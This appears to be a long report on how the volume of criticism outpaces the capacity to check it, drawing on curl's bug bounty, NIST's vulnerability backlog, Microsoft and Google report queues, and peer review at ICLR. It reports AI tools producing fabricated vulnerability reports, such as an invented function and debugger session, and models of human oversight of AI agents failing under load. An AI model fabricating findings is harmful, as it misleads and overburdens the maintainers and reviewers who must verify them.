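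A long queue also changes how carefully it makes sense to check. Every hour spent on one claim delays all the claims behind it, so V rises as the queue grows, and the break-even precision rises with it. Bartolucci and Vivo model this for people reviewing AI-written drafts. Their ideal reviewer skips every draft whose estimated risk of error is below some threshold, and raises the threshold when time is short. In one example with invented numbers, risky drafts become more common, the queue gets longer, and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore accepts more doubtful drafts without checking them at the same time as such drafts become more common. This result comes from a model, not from observing real reviewers, but it suggests that oversight can degrade even if nobody is careless or tired.

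The tolerable delay depends on what happens during the wait. *SARC* (2026) applies queue formulas to AI agents that must ask a person before taking certain actions. If the average wait for an answer is longer than the time available to undo the action, the safeguard is too slow to work. The rule for when an agent must ask therefore has to fit the number of people available to answer. In the paper's design, an action counts as refused if nobody can respond in time.

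### What sorting by priority can and cannot do

The usual response to a queue is triage, which puts urgent claims first. *The M/M/1 system with priorities*, a set of course notes, works through an example that fits the team with eight arrivals a week and capacity for ten. Suppose two of the eight are urgent. Without sorting, every claim takes 2.5 working days on average. If the adjudicator interrupts the current claim to handle an urgent one, urgent claims take about 0.6 days and the others 3.1. If the adjudicator finishes the current claim first, urgent claims take 1 day and the others 3. The average over all eight claims is 2.5 days in both cases.

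Kleinrock (1965) proved a general version of this in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*. The sum of the groups' average waits, each weighted by the share of the adjudicator's time that the group takes up, is the same under a broad class of sorting rules. Under these rules, a shorter wait for one group means a longer wait for another.

Judging the quickest claims first can still lower the average wait per claim. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, compares this to letting someone with a single page go ahead of someone with a whole report at a copying machine. It could be a poor rule for security reports, because a crude fabrication is often quicker to judge than a serious flaw. The most important cases could then be left waiting even though the average wait was low.

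Sorting does not fix an overload either. Suppose a team has thirty hours a week and needs three for each claim, so it can judge ten. If 11 claims arrive each week and two are urgent, the urgent ones still take 0.6 days under the drop-everything rule, but the backlog of other claims grows by one a week. Sorting also takes time away from judging. Fifteen minutes of triage for each of the 11 arrivals uses almost three hours, which leaves time to judge only nine claims. Triage that rejects some claims outright reduces the load, at the risk of rejecting a serious one unread.

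The US standards institute NIST has had to make this choice. It runs the National Vulnerability Database, where analysts used to try to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every published CVE. Someone has already accepted these flaws, so the work is not quite the same as judging claims, but the queue behaves the same way. NIST (2026) announced in April that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up. "Our backlog keeps increasing too," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

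NIST now prioritizes certain groups of CVEs, including those in software the federal government uses. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category named "Not Scheduled". NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and lets users request an analysis by email.

### A $315 scan and a $128,000 bill

AI has greatly widened the gap between the cost of producing claims and the cost of checking them. In his October slides, Stenberg quotes the example of an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings, which would take $128,000 of an engineer's time to triage.

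Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* assumes that a security engineer costs $72 an hour and spends half an hour on each finding. At that rate, checking the scan's 3,560 findings would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,160. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check, roughly 400 times as much. A free scan would have cut the total bill by only a quarter of one percent.

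The $128,000 is an estimate by a vendor, Contrast Security, and nobody actually spent it. The half hour is an assumption, which the company calls conservative, though it admits that many of the findings are not worth triaging. Contrast Security sells software that protects applications while they run, as an alternative to relying on scans. One of its sales pages, *Mythos finds the flaw. Contrast stops the exploit*, uses the same half hour to estimate a cost of $6.4 million for quarterly scans of 50 code collections.

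The assumption is plausible. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026), from a software company that runs its own bug bounty, estimates that a typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes of a senior engineer's time. Reviewing only the 1,000 findings that the scan rated as high-severity would cost $36,000. At the low end of curl's figures, an hour and a half per report, reviewing all 3,560 findings would cost about $384,000. The true cost could fall between these figures or outside them.

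Whether the scan was worth its large bill depends on how many findings were real, and Contrast Security doesn't give its precision. The company calls the vast majority of findings noise and describes two supposedly critical ones that turned out to be harmless. If 1% were real, each confirmed flaw would cost $3,600 to find, which is cheap for a flaw that could expose customer data but not for one that no user would ever notice.

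Paying for a better critic shifted costs but did not clearly reduce them. The company also tried a more elaborate scan, with a separate AI agent for each type of vulnerability. It produced better findings, but the company stopped it early to save money. Extrapolating from the partial results, the company estimated that a full scan would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 including triage.

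Keeping a record of old verdicts may save less work than hoped. When the company ran the cheap scanner three times on a smaller program, only 17% of the distinct findings appeared in all three runs, so each new scan is likely to produce claims that nobody has judged.

A company that scans its own code pays both to produce claims and to check them, so it has a reason to stop when the total gets too high. In a bug bounty, the critic pays only to produce them. If a claim costs 9 cents to produce and a valid one earns $500, a critic who faces no penalty for being wrong makes a profit as long as more than about one claim in 5,600 is right. At that rate, with each check costing $36, the project would spend about $200,000 on checking for each real flaw, before paying the reward.

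## What the flood of reports did to curl and other software projects

curl ran a bug bounty of this kind for more than six years. Six years in, Stenberg posted the totals under his username, bagder. Of 520 reports, 78 were confirmed vulnerabilities and 104 described ordinary bugs. He had marked only 11 as "AI slop", his label for worthless AI-written reports, and the other 327 failed for a variety of reasons. The confirmed share was 15%, the same as at the start of 2024, and no report was waiting for a verdict.

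### The bounty's last year

The reports that arrived in 2025 were much worse than that average. By early July, Stenberg wrote, about 5% of the year's submissions had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. About 20% were AI slop, and he often suspected AI behind other bad reports too. At two reports a week, the team was confirming roughly one vulnerability every ten weeks. If each report took the team 1.5 to 12 hours, as he estimated, the team spent 30 to 240 hours checking reports for each vulnerability it confirmed. When 15% of reports were genuine, it would have taken 10 to 80 hours.

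December was busier still, with six reports in one week, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 13 December 2025. Two were clearly slop and one was a real problem. Twelve arrived through HackerOne the next week and the team confirmed none of them, though it received some good reports by email. In his email of 20 December, Stenberg wrote that it felt as if he had done nothing but deal with reports all week. Yet AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication in mid-December. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026), a blog post that quotes a Swedish news site, adds that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

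curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Reports largely dried up in February. But GitHub suited the team badly, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, explains. It emailed the full text of every confidential report to the team, and it offered no way to publish the rejected ones or label them as slop. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. Stenberg wondered whether this would open the gates again to the people who had been sending junk.

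### Fewer fabrications, more work

The reports came back without the junk. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. The confirmed share had recovered to 15 or 16%. In October, Stenberg (2026) described made-up reports in *ignore the slop* as "practically gone" since the spring, although every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent.

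The share of reports that were confirmed had returned to its earlier level, but the mix of other reports had changed. The table compares the bounty's first six years with 2026. The weekly figure for 2026 comes from Stenberg's email of 18 April, in which he gave the average gap between reports as 20 hours.

| | First six years of the bounty | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 1.7 | 8.4 (in April) |
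| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 15% | 15–16% |
| Ordinary bugs | 20% | 43% |
| Neither | 65% | about 40% |

Reports of ordinary bugs filed as vulnerabilities grew the most, from about one every three weeks to three or four a week in April 2026. The problems they describe are minor, but the team has to do most of a security assessment to find that out. Of the seven reports received in one April week, the team confirmed one. Stenberg wrote in an email on 11 April that many recent reports had turned out to be about plain bugs or unclear documentation, and that very few reporters contribute a fix.

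Fabrications, such as the imaginary function and invented debugger session in the HTTP/3 report, have nearly disappeared, but it may be too strong to say that false reports have vanished. The last row of the table shows that about four reports in ten were still neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Because curl received so many more reports, that was over three a week in April, compared with about one a week during the bounty's first six years. Stenberg gives no breakdown of this group, but it probably includes duplicates, which he says have become common, and complaints about behaviour that curl's developers intended.

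At a precision of 15%, the number of reports the team received that were not vulnerabilities rose from one or two a week at the old volume to seven a week at the April 2026 volume. Most of those seven were well written, and many were accurate.

### A spring of overload and a month off

On Thursday 14 May, a public holiday, eighteen reports arrived within 24 hours. In an email of 18 May, Stenberg compared this to two months' worth of reports two years earlier. The team had assessed most of the eighteen by the following Monday, partly because nobody knew when the next such day would come.

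In *The pressure*, published on 26 May, Stenberg (2026) writes that reports were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024 and that he was spending almost all his days on them. He was working more than ever, although he already considered a fifty-hour week normal, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He was also worried about his teammates, and wrote that a list of possible security problems takes a mental toll when you have no control over it. The reports also kept him from reviewing code that contributors had submitted, for which he apologised in an email to curl's mailing list on 5 June.

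The curl team still judged nearly every report, so under the definitions given earlier its oversight was not exhausted. There is also no direct evidence that its verdicts got worse. The team kept up by working longer hours and neglecting other work, which a count of open reports would not show.

In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced on 15 June that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. Customers with paid support contracts would still get full service. The team postponed its next release by two weeks to leave time for whatever had piled up by August.

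In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing features, improving documentation and taking holidays. One person emailed him a vulnerability report anyway, and he ignored it. The CVE programme's rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws, but no such case came up. He had thought worried companies might buy support contracts to cover the pause, but none did, and he concluded that they were not worried.

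However, a quiet month is weak evidence that pausing is safe. Flaws that curl rates as high-severity are so rare that the chance of one in an average month is perhaps one in twenty. Stenberg also acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had found anything in July. A pause may also only postpone the work. Stenberg expected a rush of reports in August, with more duplicates than usual, because reports had not really slowed down at other security teams he belongs to, which had kept accepting them.

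### One dangerous flaw and twenty-one lesser ones

In May, Stenberg wrote that every vulnerability found in curl over the last few years had been of low or medium severity. On 15 September, six weeks after the pause, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a more serious one, which she had found with OSS Scanner. A malicious server could interrupt an upload over HTTP/2 so that curl kept using memory it had already freed. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, under the right conditions, get curl to run the data as a program.

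According to Stenberg, an attack works only if the upload is roughly the right size, the attacker knows what kind of processor the victim uses, and the program reserves memory in an order that suits the attack. A failed attempt would most likely just crash curl. For these reasons the team rated the flaw high rather than critical. Even so, it was only the third flaw since 2021 to be rated that high.

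The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward. They released the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report, along with fixes for twenty-one less serious vulnerabilities. If the same report had arrived on 1 July, nobody would have read it for 33 days. At the same working pace, users would have waited about two months for the fix instead of one, while anyone with a similar tool could have found the flaw independently.

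The twenty-two vulnerabilities did not all arrive together, but the reports that matter come through the same channel as all the others, and often from the same tools. The scanner that found this flaw also sent curl 45 claims in November, none of which the team rated above low. A maintainer who had seen only those claims might reasonably have stopped reading the scanner's output.

Shortly after the release, curl received about ten new reports a day for several days. Stenberg estimates that each report takes at least an hour and a half, so ten reports take at least fifteen hours. He wrote in an email on 24 October that the surge had convinced him the project had to act. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, and only high and critical flaws stay private.

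Confidentiality had been a basic courtesy of security work, so handling minor flaws in public was a big step. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that each report will take as much work as before, but he hopes that more people will share it by commenting on whether a flaw matters or checking that a fix is complete. The drawback is that attackers can read about lesser flaws before users get a release that fixes them. Someone might also publish a serious flaw after mistaking it for a minor one, but he considers this risk small because researchers almost never understate what they have found. Over 90% of the submissions of the last few years could quickly be assessed as below high severity, so the rule covers nearly all reports.

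By mid-November 2026, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, slightly more than the bounty had produced in its first six years. In April, Stenberg had predicted about 50 for the whole year, and in June, more than 70. A good part of the total came from engineers at the security company Aisle, who worked closely with the curl team and had found 35 published vulnerabilities over the past year or so.

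### Do outside reports still deserve an answer?

Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team of the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), that maintainers no longer owe outside reporters what they used to. In his view, an open-source maintainer may ignore an ordinary bug report, because it is a gift and creates no obligation. Vulnerability reports were an exception because the researcher offered a rare insight and kept it secret until the maintainers had a fix. In return, the maintainers answered promptly and gave credit.

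Valsorda argues that language models have made it nearly worthless for a researcher to find a flaw and keep quiet about it while maintainers fix it. The models find flaws about as well as almost any researcher, so maintainers can run them on their own code. Attackers can run them too, so a researcher's silence protects users much less. The ability to tell which findings are real is now scarce, and a stranger can't help with that, so sorting through outside reports is about as productive as sorting through a model's raw output. Valsorda thinks maintainers should spend their time on triage, quick fixes and prevention instead.

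He is uneasy about where this leads. A few days before writing the piece, he had argued that curl's July pause went too far, because dropping a security report felt "viscerally wrong". By the time he wrote it, he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

Stenberg argues that maintainers cannot ignore reports. He was answering people who object to AI on ethical grounds and tell him to ignore anything made with it, and he doesn't mention Valsorda. His main reason is that AI-assisted reports identify real vulnerabilities, and a project that ignores them leaves its users exposed. He also points to curl's reputation and to the customers who pay him and some colleagues for secure releases.

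In practice, curl's position and Valsorda's are closer than they sound. curl refused all reports for a month, and its October rule removes, at least for lesser flaws, the secrecy that Valsorda considers obsolete. They differ over whether a stranger's report still tells maintainers something they could not easily find out for themselves. The September flaw suggests that it sometimes does. The curl team was already using at least four AI tools on its own code by June, but someone outside the project found the worst flaw in years. Valsorda could reply that a team with no reports to check would have had time to run better tools. He also makes an exception for reporters whom the maintainers already trust, which would cover Aisle and possibly an engineer at Anthropic. His argument is strongest when applied to anonymous reports of low-severity flaws, which make up most of what curl receives.

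Casey Ellis, who helped build the bounty platform Bugcrowd, considers the dispute from the perspective of the people who sort the reports. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) rejects the idea that triage is a repetitive, hard-to-get-wrong job that a company can fix by hiring more people. Obvious junk is quick to close, but a plausible report takes a skilled person an hour to rule out.

Bugcrowd and others designed their queues so that a real vulnerability would almost never be rejected. Ellis still thinks the principle is right. A reviewer who takes a false report seriously loses an hour, but rejecting a real one means missing the bug and perhaps losing the researcher's goodwill, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it. But giving every plausible report the benefit of the doubt was practical only while few plausible reports were wrong. He regards restrictions on who may submit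 as a temporary measure at best, because they don't help the people who have to judge the reports that get through.

Ellis and Valsorda agree that judging reports is the bottleneck, but Ellis draws the opposite conclusion about strangers, since a vulnerability is a risk no matter who found it. His doubts about hiring are in some tension with Stenberg's wish in May that companies would pay for more curl developers, though both can be right. More adjudicators would shorten the queue only if they could tell a harmless crash from an exploitable one, and newcomers have to learn that from people who are already short of time. Stenberg wrote that it was a little late for such help to make a difference in the short term.

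### How far other projects share the problem

Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other open-source projects had noticed the same change. People from 27 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, said they had. He calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers who were struggling had more reason to answer. The poll shows that curl is not a special case, but it includes no figures for the other projects.

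The Internet Bug Bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws in open-source software, had paused its payouts by April. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne explained that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted", which is a complaint about too many real flaws. Node.js, a widely used platform for running web applications, lost its rewards as a result but kept accepting reports through HackerOne.

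Invalid reports were still a problem at Google six months after fabricated ones had almost disappeared at curl. In early October, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the decision to a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions that overwhelmed reviewers, and *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) also blames a flood of AI submissions. Google had already warned about hallucinated bugs and low-impact issues in March, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

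Ellis reports figures from a talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's own queue. Submissions had grown tenfold to around 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and then fallen to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported issue does not exist, so 24% of 10,000 reports takes at least 2,400 hours a month, or about fifteen engineers working full time. Even if the 42% had applied when Microsoft received only 1,000 reports a month, the same work would have taken 420 hours, so the wasted work grew several times over although the share of invalid reports fell.

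### Payment or better models

curl's decision to stop paying looks like a natural experiment, in which someone makes a change for practical reasons and observers can compare what happened before and after. The fabricated reports stopped at about the time the money did. Unfortunately two other things changed in the same few months. curl moved to GitHub and back, and AI models got better.

The move is the easiest of the three to discount, because the junk reports did not return when curl was back on HackerOne in March. The move may well explain part of the quiet in February, as Stenberg suspected, since people who sent junk may not have known where to send it.

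Better models explain some of the change. The good AI-assisted reports of December 2025 arrived while curl was still paying for reports, so the improvement began before the bounty ended. Other projects noticed a rise in good reports in the same spring, which curl's decision is very unlikely to have caused. At Microsoft, which pays for reports, the share with nothing to fix also fell, although better filtering could have contributed.

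On the other hand, Google's reporters had access to the same improved models and were still sending many invalid reports in October to a programme that offered money. Better models make it easier to send a true report but don't prevent false ones, and a reward gives people a reason to send reports that may be false. This suggests that ending the payments helped curl, but doesn't prove it, because Google's programme covers different software and may attract different people.

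Both causes were probably at work, but we can't tell from curl's figures how much each contributed, because we don't know what would have happened if curl had kept paying through the spring. Ending the payments reduced the volume of reports for a month or so at most. Most of the people who now report flaws to curl evidently don't need to be paid, so dropping a bounty may not shorten a project's queue.

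Node.js could provide a somewhat cleaner test because it lost its rewards without leaving HackerOne. Comparing its reports before and after would at least rule out the change of platform as a cause. It would not rule out better models, since the rewards ended in the same spring. Some project would have to start paying rewards again and count how many fabricated reports came back to rule those out.

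## How peer review settles disputed criticisms

When someone sends curl a false report, the maintainers have to check it. In peer review, the criticised paper's authors do most of the checking. They lose the most if a false critique stands, so they will usually look hard for the passage that refutes it. The adjudicator can then, at least in principle, compare the critique with the reply instead of rereading the paper.

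### Who does what

Most of the research on these disputes uses records from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews and the authors' replies, even for rejected papers. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes how ICLR handled submissions in 2022. Three or four reviewers each independently write comments on a paper and score it. The authors then post their rebuttals, after which the reviewers can question the authors, discuss the paper with one another and change their scores. Finally, an area chair, who oversees a group of papers, writes a meta-review that weighs the arguments, and the programme chairs accept or reject the paper.

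The area chair is the main adjudicator but has little time for any single critique. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which presents an automatic checker for review comments, points out that an area chair cannot reread each paper to check every comment. The area chairs who took part in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) found coordinating reviewers and authors their most frustrating task, and much of it was sending reminders. Sixteen of them tried to build consensus by urging reviewers with outlying views or weak arguments to read the other reviews. Only three used the authors' replies to judge the quality of the reviews, though some also considered how fully a rebuttal answered the reviewers' concerns. An area chair who mainly wants the reviewers to agree may never rule on the individual critiques.

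### Where the cost of a false critique falls

One reviewer complained that a paper's results were hard to reproduce because the researchers had tested only Gopher, a language model that was not publicly available. Song and colleagues show that the paper had a passage on reproducibility that pointed to an appendix with results from a public model. The authors could refute the criticism with a single reference. Anyone else would have had to search the paper and its appendices, and an area chair who didn't might have counted a non-existent weakness against the paper.

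Nobody seems to have measured how much time authors spend on rebuttals, but it must be considerable. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) reports that authors replied to 73% of the 46,353 reviews at ICLR 2025, or nearly 34,000. At two hours per reply, that would be about 68,000 hours. Some of this time is well spent, since answering a serious critique can improve the paper, but answering a false one improves it only if the authors reword a passage that misled the reviewer.

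*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) provides a better measure of how long it takes to check critiques without relying on a paper's authors. Fifteen graduate students judged the reviews of 40 ICLR papers, with three students on each paper. They spent 244 hours in total, about two hours per student and paper. A language model had already split the reviews into separate points and spelled out the premises behind each argument. At that rate, an area chair with ten papers would need twenty hours to check every point once.

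The students' verdicts were not very reliable, even though the students had already had a chance to correct clear mistakes and could read the authors' replies. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. The median across five groups of students was 0.49, and the lowest was 0.25.

### How often critiques are wrong

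Ryu and colleagues call a weakness "misinformed" if it is incorrect or rests on an incorrect premise about the paper, and a question misinformed if the paper already answers it. By these definitions, 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed.

Song and colleagues found much lower figures for most of ReviewFact, their October 2026 collection of 9,267 review comments on 217 papers. They reused expert judgements from three earlier projects, including *ReviewScore*, and applied one definition of factual error to all of them: a statement about the reviewed paper that the paper does not support.

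| Source | What the experts judged | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *ReviewScore* | Weaknesses, machine learning | 15.2% |
| *ReviewScore* | Questions, machine learning | 26.4% |
| ReviewFact | Comments, language processing | 4.8% (308 of 6,466) |
| ReviewFact | Arguments, machine learning | 21.3% (46 of 216) |
| ReviewFact | Comments, natural sciences | 2.5% (65 of 2,585) |

The highest rate in ReviewFact is more than eight times the lowest, although the definition is the same. Much of this difference probably comes from how the experts reached their verdicts. In language processing and the natural sciences, they gave each comment a single verdict, even though a comment often makes several assertions. The machine-learning part contains only arguments, which give reasons for a conclusion. There the students rated every premise separately, and an argument counts as wrong if even one premise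 is false. Of the 933 premises from *ReviewScore* that Song and colleagues used in a separate test, 54 (5.8%) were false. If an argument has four premises and each has a 5.8% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.942⁴, or 21%. This is almost exactly the machine-learning rate in the table. That high rate may therefore reflect a stricter test rather than more careless reviewers.

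The definition matters most in the natural sciences. Experts there judged 315 comments incorrect, about 11% of the total, but many were errors of judgement, such as an unreasonable request or an exaggerated concern, which ReviewFact leaves out. The 2.5% is probably somewhat too low even for factual errors, because the researchers could classify an incorrect comment only if the expert had written a reason, and only 178 of the 315 had one. Of those, 65 were factual errors. If the same share of the other 137 were factual errors, the rate would be a little over 4%.

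The choice of papers may push the *ReviewScore* figures the other way. The students picked papers close to their own research, and several, such as LoRA and ReAct, have since become very well known and influential. Reviewers who found fault with such papers may have been wrong more often than usual. ReviewFact also includes some AI-written comments, but they make little difference to the rate for language processing, which is 4.6% without them.

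Almost all the factual errors in the language-processing reviews were of two kinds. In 149 cases the reviewer had misread the paper, and in 145 the reviewer had complained that something was missing when it was there. The second kind of complaint takes little effort for a reviewer to make or for the authors to refute.

Critiques about value are harder to settle. One reviewer called a paper's experimental findings "somewhat trivial", and no passage in the paper could prove that right or wrong. In the *ReviewScore* data, the students agreed least about claims like this one, made without supporting reasons, and most about whether the paper answered a question. The pattern was similar in a preliminary study by the same team, in which three students looked for low-quality points in reviews. At least two usually agreed that a reviewer had misunderstood something, but when one objected that a point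 was minor, unclear or beyond the paper's scope, the other two usually disagreed. In this report's terms, people agree more readily on which critiques are false than on which are minor.

Expertise in the field may narrow that difference. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the source of ReviewFact's natural-science comments, 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature journals. They often agreed on questions of method because they shared their field's standards. But they could disagree even when a fact in the paper seemed to settle the matter, because one had checked the fact while the other had judged the critique more broadly.

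### Using the area chair's verdict

Another way to estimate the error rate is to look at disputes that an area chair has already ruled on. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) did this for *CoCoReviewBench* with 3,900 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS. They used language models to split the reviews into individual opinions, identify those that the papers' authors had explicitly rejected, and determine from the meta-review who had been right.

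By this method, 75.7% of the papers and 36.8% of the reviews had at least one opinion that the authors had successfully disputed. These figures are much higher than ReviewFact's because a review here contains nine to ten opinions, and one mistake is enough to count it. After merging opinions that made the same point, the researchers had about 115,900 and kept 108,600 as correct, discarding roughly 6%, which is not far from ReviewFact's 4.8%.

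The verdicts are unreliable, though. When doctoral students checked a sample of 50 papers, they found that the models had labelled disputes between reviewers and authors correctly 66.8% of the time. The figure was 79.8% for accepted papers but only 50.0% for rejected ones. Deng and colleagues explain that when a meta-review was negative overall and did not discuss the disputed point, the students tended to side with the reviewer. The students may have been right, or they may have inferred from the rejection that the reviewer had a point. We often can't tell which from the written record.

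That is a limitation of the meta-reviews as much as of the method. A language model rated their coverage of the main disputed points below 3 out of 5 on average, even for papers with at least five opinions marked as incorrect. An area chair can often decide whether to accept a paper without deciding who was right about every disputed point. The collection also misses false critiques that authors never answered, or answered so politely that a model could not recognise the disagreement.

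### What rebuttals change

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey at a 2015 programming-languages conference in which 96% of authors said they should have the chance to reply to reviews. Most scores stay the same after authors reply, however, and the paper also quotes a programme chair from another conference who called the rebuttal phase "useless" except as catharsis.

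| Conference | Reviews | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2022 | 12,863 | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 17% | 81% | 1% |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 23% | 75% | 1% |

The figures for 2022 come from Huang and colleagues, who counted 2,310 raised scores, 10,374 unchanged and 179 lowered. ICLR's website shows only the latest version of each review, so they copied the site before and after the rebuttals. Kargaran and colleagues did the same for 2024 and 2025.

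Because each paper has several reviewers, these changes affect a larger share of papers than the percentages above. About half of the papers at ICLR 2025 saw their average score rise at least slightly. The conference accepted 56% of those papers, compared with 8% of papers whose average did not change. That gap overstates the effect of a good rebuttal, because the papers that gained had started with higher scores (5.2 on average, against 4.3) and most changes took place near the borderline, where a small improvement can decide the outcome. By a more cautious measure, nearly 20% of the papers ranked in the top 30% before the rebuttals were no longer there afterwards. ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions, so the rebuttal phase plausibly changes the outcome for a substantial minority of papers near the top.

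It is much less clear that the arguments in the rebuttals cause these changes. Kargaran and colleagues tried to predict whether a reviewer would raise, keep or lower a score. The best predictor was the reviewer's own first score, followed by the other reviewers' average score. Replies that offered evidence were associated with higher scores and vague defences with unchanged ones, but these links were weaker and less certain. The researchers describe all of these relationships as correlations.

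Some scores rose without any rebuttal. Reviewers changed many scores, mostly upward, within an hour of the reviews becoming visible, when few authors could have written a proper reply. At ICLR 2022, scores rose in 2.8% of the 3,089 reviews that authors never answered. The rate for answered reviews works out to about 23%. Part of that difference must come from authors who didn't reply because their scores were hopeless.

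Reviewers who see their colleagues' scores may simply move towards them. At ICLR, disagreement between reviewers fell by 9 to 10% during the rebuttal phase, and by far more for the best papers. *Paper Copilot* (2025) likewise found that highly rated papers at ICLR 2025 moved up, while rejected ones barely changed. Experiments on social influence have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues mention one in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from invented colleagues, and a randomised trial at ICML that found no herding in reviewers' discussions. Scores could also converge because the rebuttal convinced everyone.

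### Why an unchanged score does not vindicate the critique

A reviewer who reads a rebuttal may keep the score because of anchoring, the tendency to adjust a first estimate too little when new information arrives, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the critique was right. Liu and colleagues tested for anchoring in a randomised trial with 108 researchers who had or were studying for a doctorate in computing.

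Each participant reviewed the same invented paper, about a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops. Its main result was an animated graph in which a rating rose from 2.21 to 2.63. Half the participants saw the animation. The others saw a frozen frame, in which the rating had reached only 2.23, so the tool seemed almost useless. After they submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and let them revise their scores. Because the fault was technical, nobody had a reason to hold it against the paper's authors.

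| | Frozen graph, first score | Same reviewers, revised | Working graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evidence for the conclusions (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of the people who had seen the working graph all along, so the trial found no evidence of anchoring. This is only weak evidence against anchoring in the overall score, because the frozen graph had lowered that score only a little, which left little room for anchoring to show, and scores varied more than the researchers had planned for. The result for the evidence score is more convincing, because the frozen graph had clearly lowered it and the correction made up the whole difference. However, the participants had no colleagues watching and never had to admit a mistake, as a reviewer who has misread a paper must.

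The trial also shows that reviewers can revise a criticism without changing their overall score. The correction removed the weakness completely, yet 39 of the 54 reviewers who had seen the frozen graph left their overall score as it was. Thirty-one revised their comment on the evidence, 22 revised the evidence score and only 15 revised the overall score. Someone who looked only at overall scores would have concluded that 72% of these reviewers stood by their criticism, although many of them had rewritten it.

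At a real conference, the reviewer may not have engaged with the rebuttal. Among the unchanged reviews at ICLR 2025, authors replied to 66%, but reviewers joined the discussion for only 39%. So in at least 27% of these reviews, the authors replied and the reviewer posted no response. The same calculation for 2024 gives at least 45%. Some of the silent reviewers may have read the reply and found it unconvincing, but the record would look the same if they had never opened it. By contrast, reviewers took part in 87% of the discussions that ended with a higher score in 2025.

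A score also sums up many critiques. A reviewer who lists four weaknesses and accepts that one was a misunderstanding may still think the other three justify rejection. ICLR's scale made small changes harder to express, because in these years reviewers could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. A reviewer who thought a paper had improved from a 3 to a 4 could not record that. Other reviewers had liked the paper from the start and had little to revise.

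A higher score isn't good evidence that the critique was false either. If a reviewer complains about a missing experiment and the authors run it, the score may rise because the critique was right. The reviewer could in theory show the difference by changing the separate soundness score, which covers whether the work is technically correct. But reviewers changed the soundness score in only 12% of the 10,728 reviews whose overall score rose in 2025. Score changes also don't show how long anyone spent on a dispute, since a careful reading and a glance can lead to the same score.

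Conferences could learn much more by asking reviewers to mark each weakness after the rebuttal as withdrawn, fixed or still standing. That would separate false criticisms from those the authors had addressed, and it would give the area chair something more specific to rule on. It would depend on reviewers returning to the discussion, which they did for about half of all reviews at ICLR 2025.

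## How often AI critics report flaws that are not there

Limited time restricts how many false critiques a human reviewer can write. An AI critic can comment on thousands of pieces of work in a day, so even a modest rate of false or minor critiques can leave people with a lot to check.

### The first AI critics

In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, participants who saw up to eight critiques from a model found fault with 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone. The researchers recognized that the critiques might have helped people notice real flaws or led them to accept imaginary ones.

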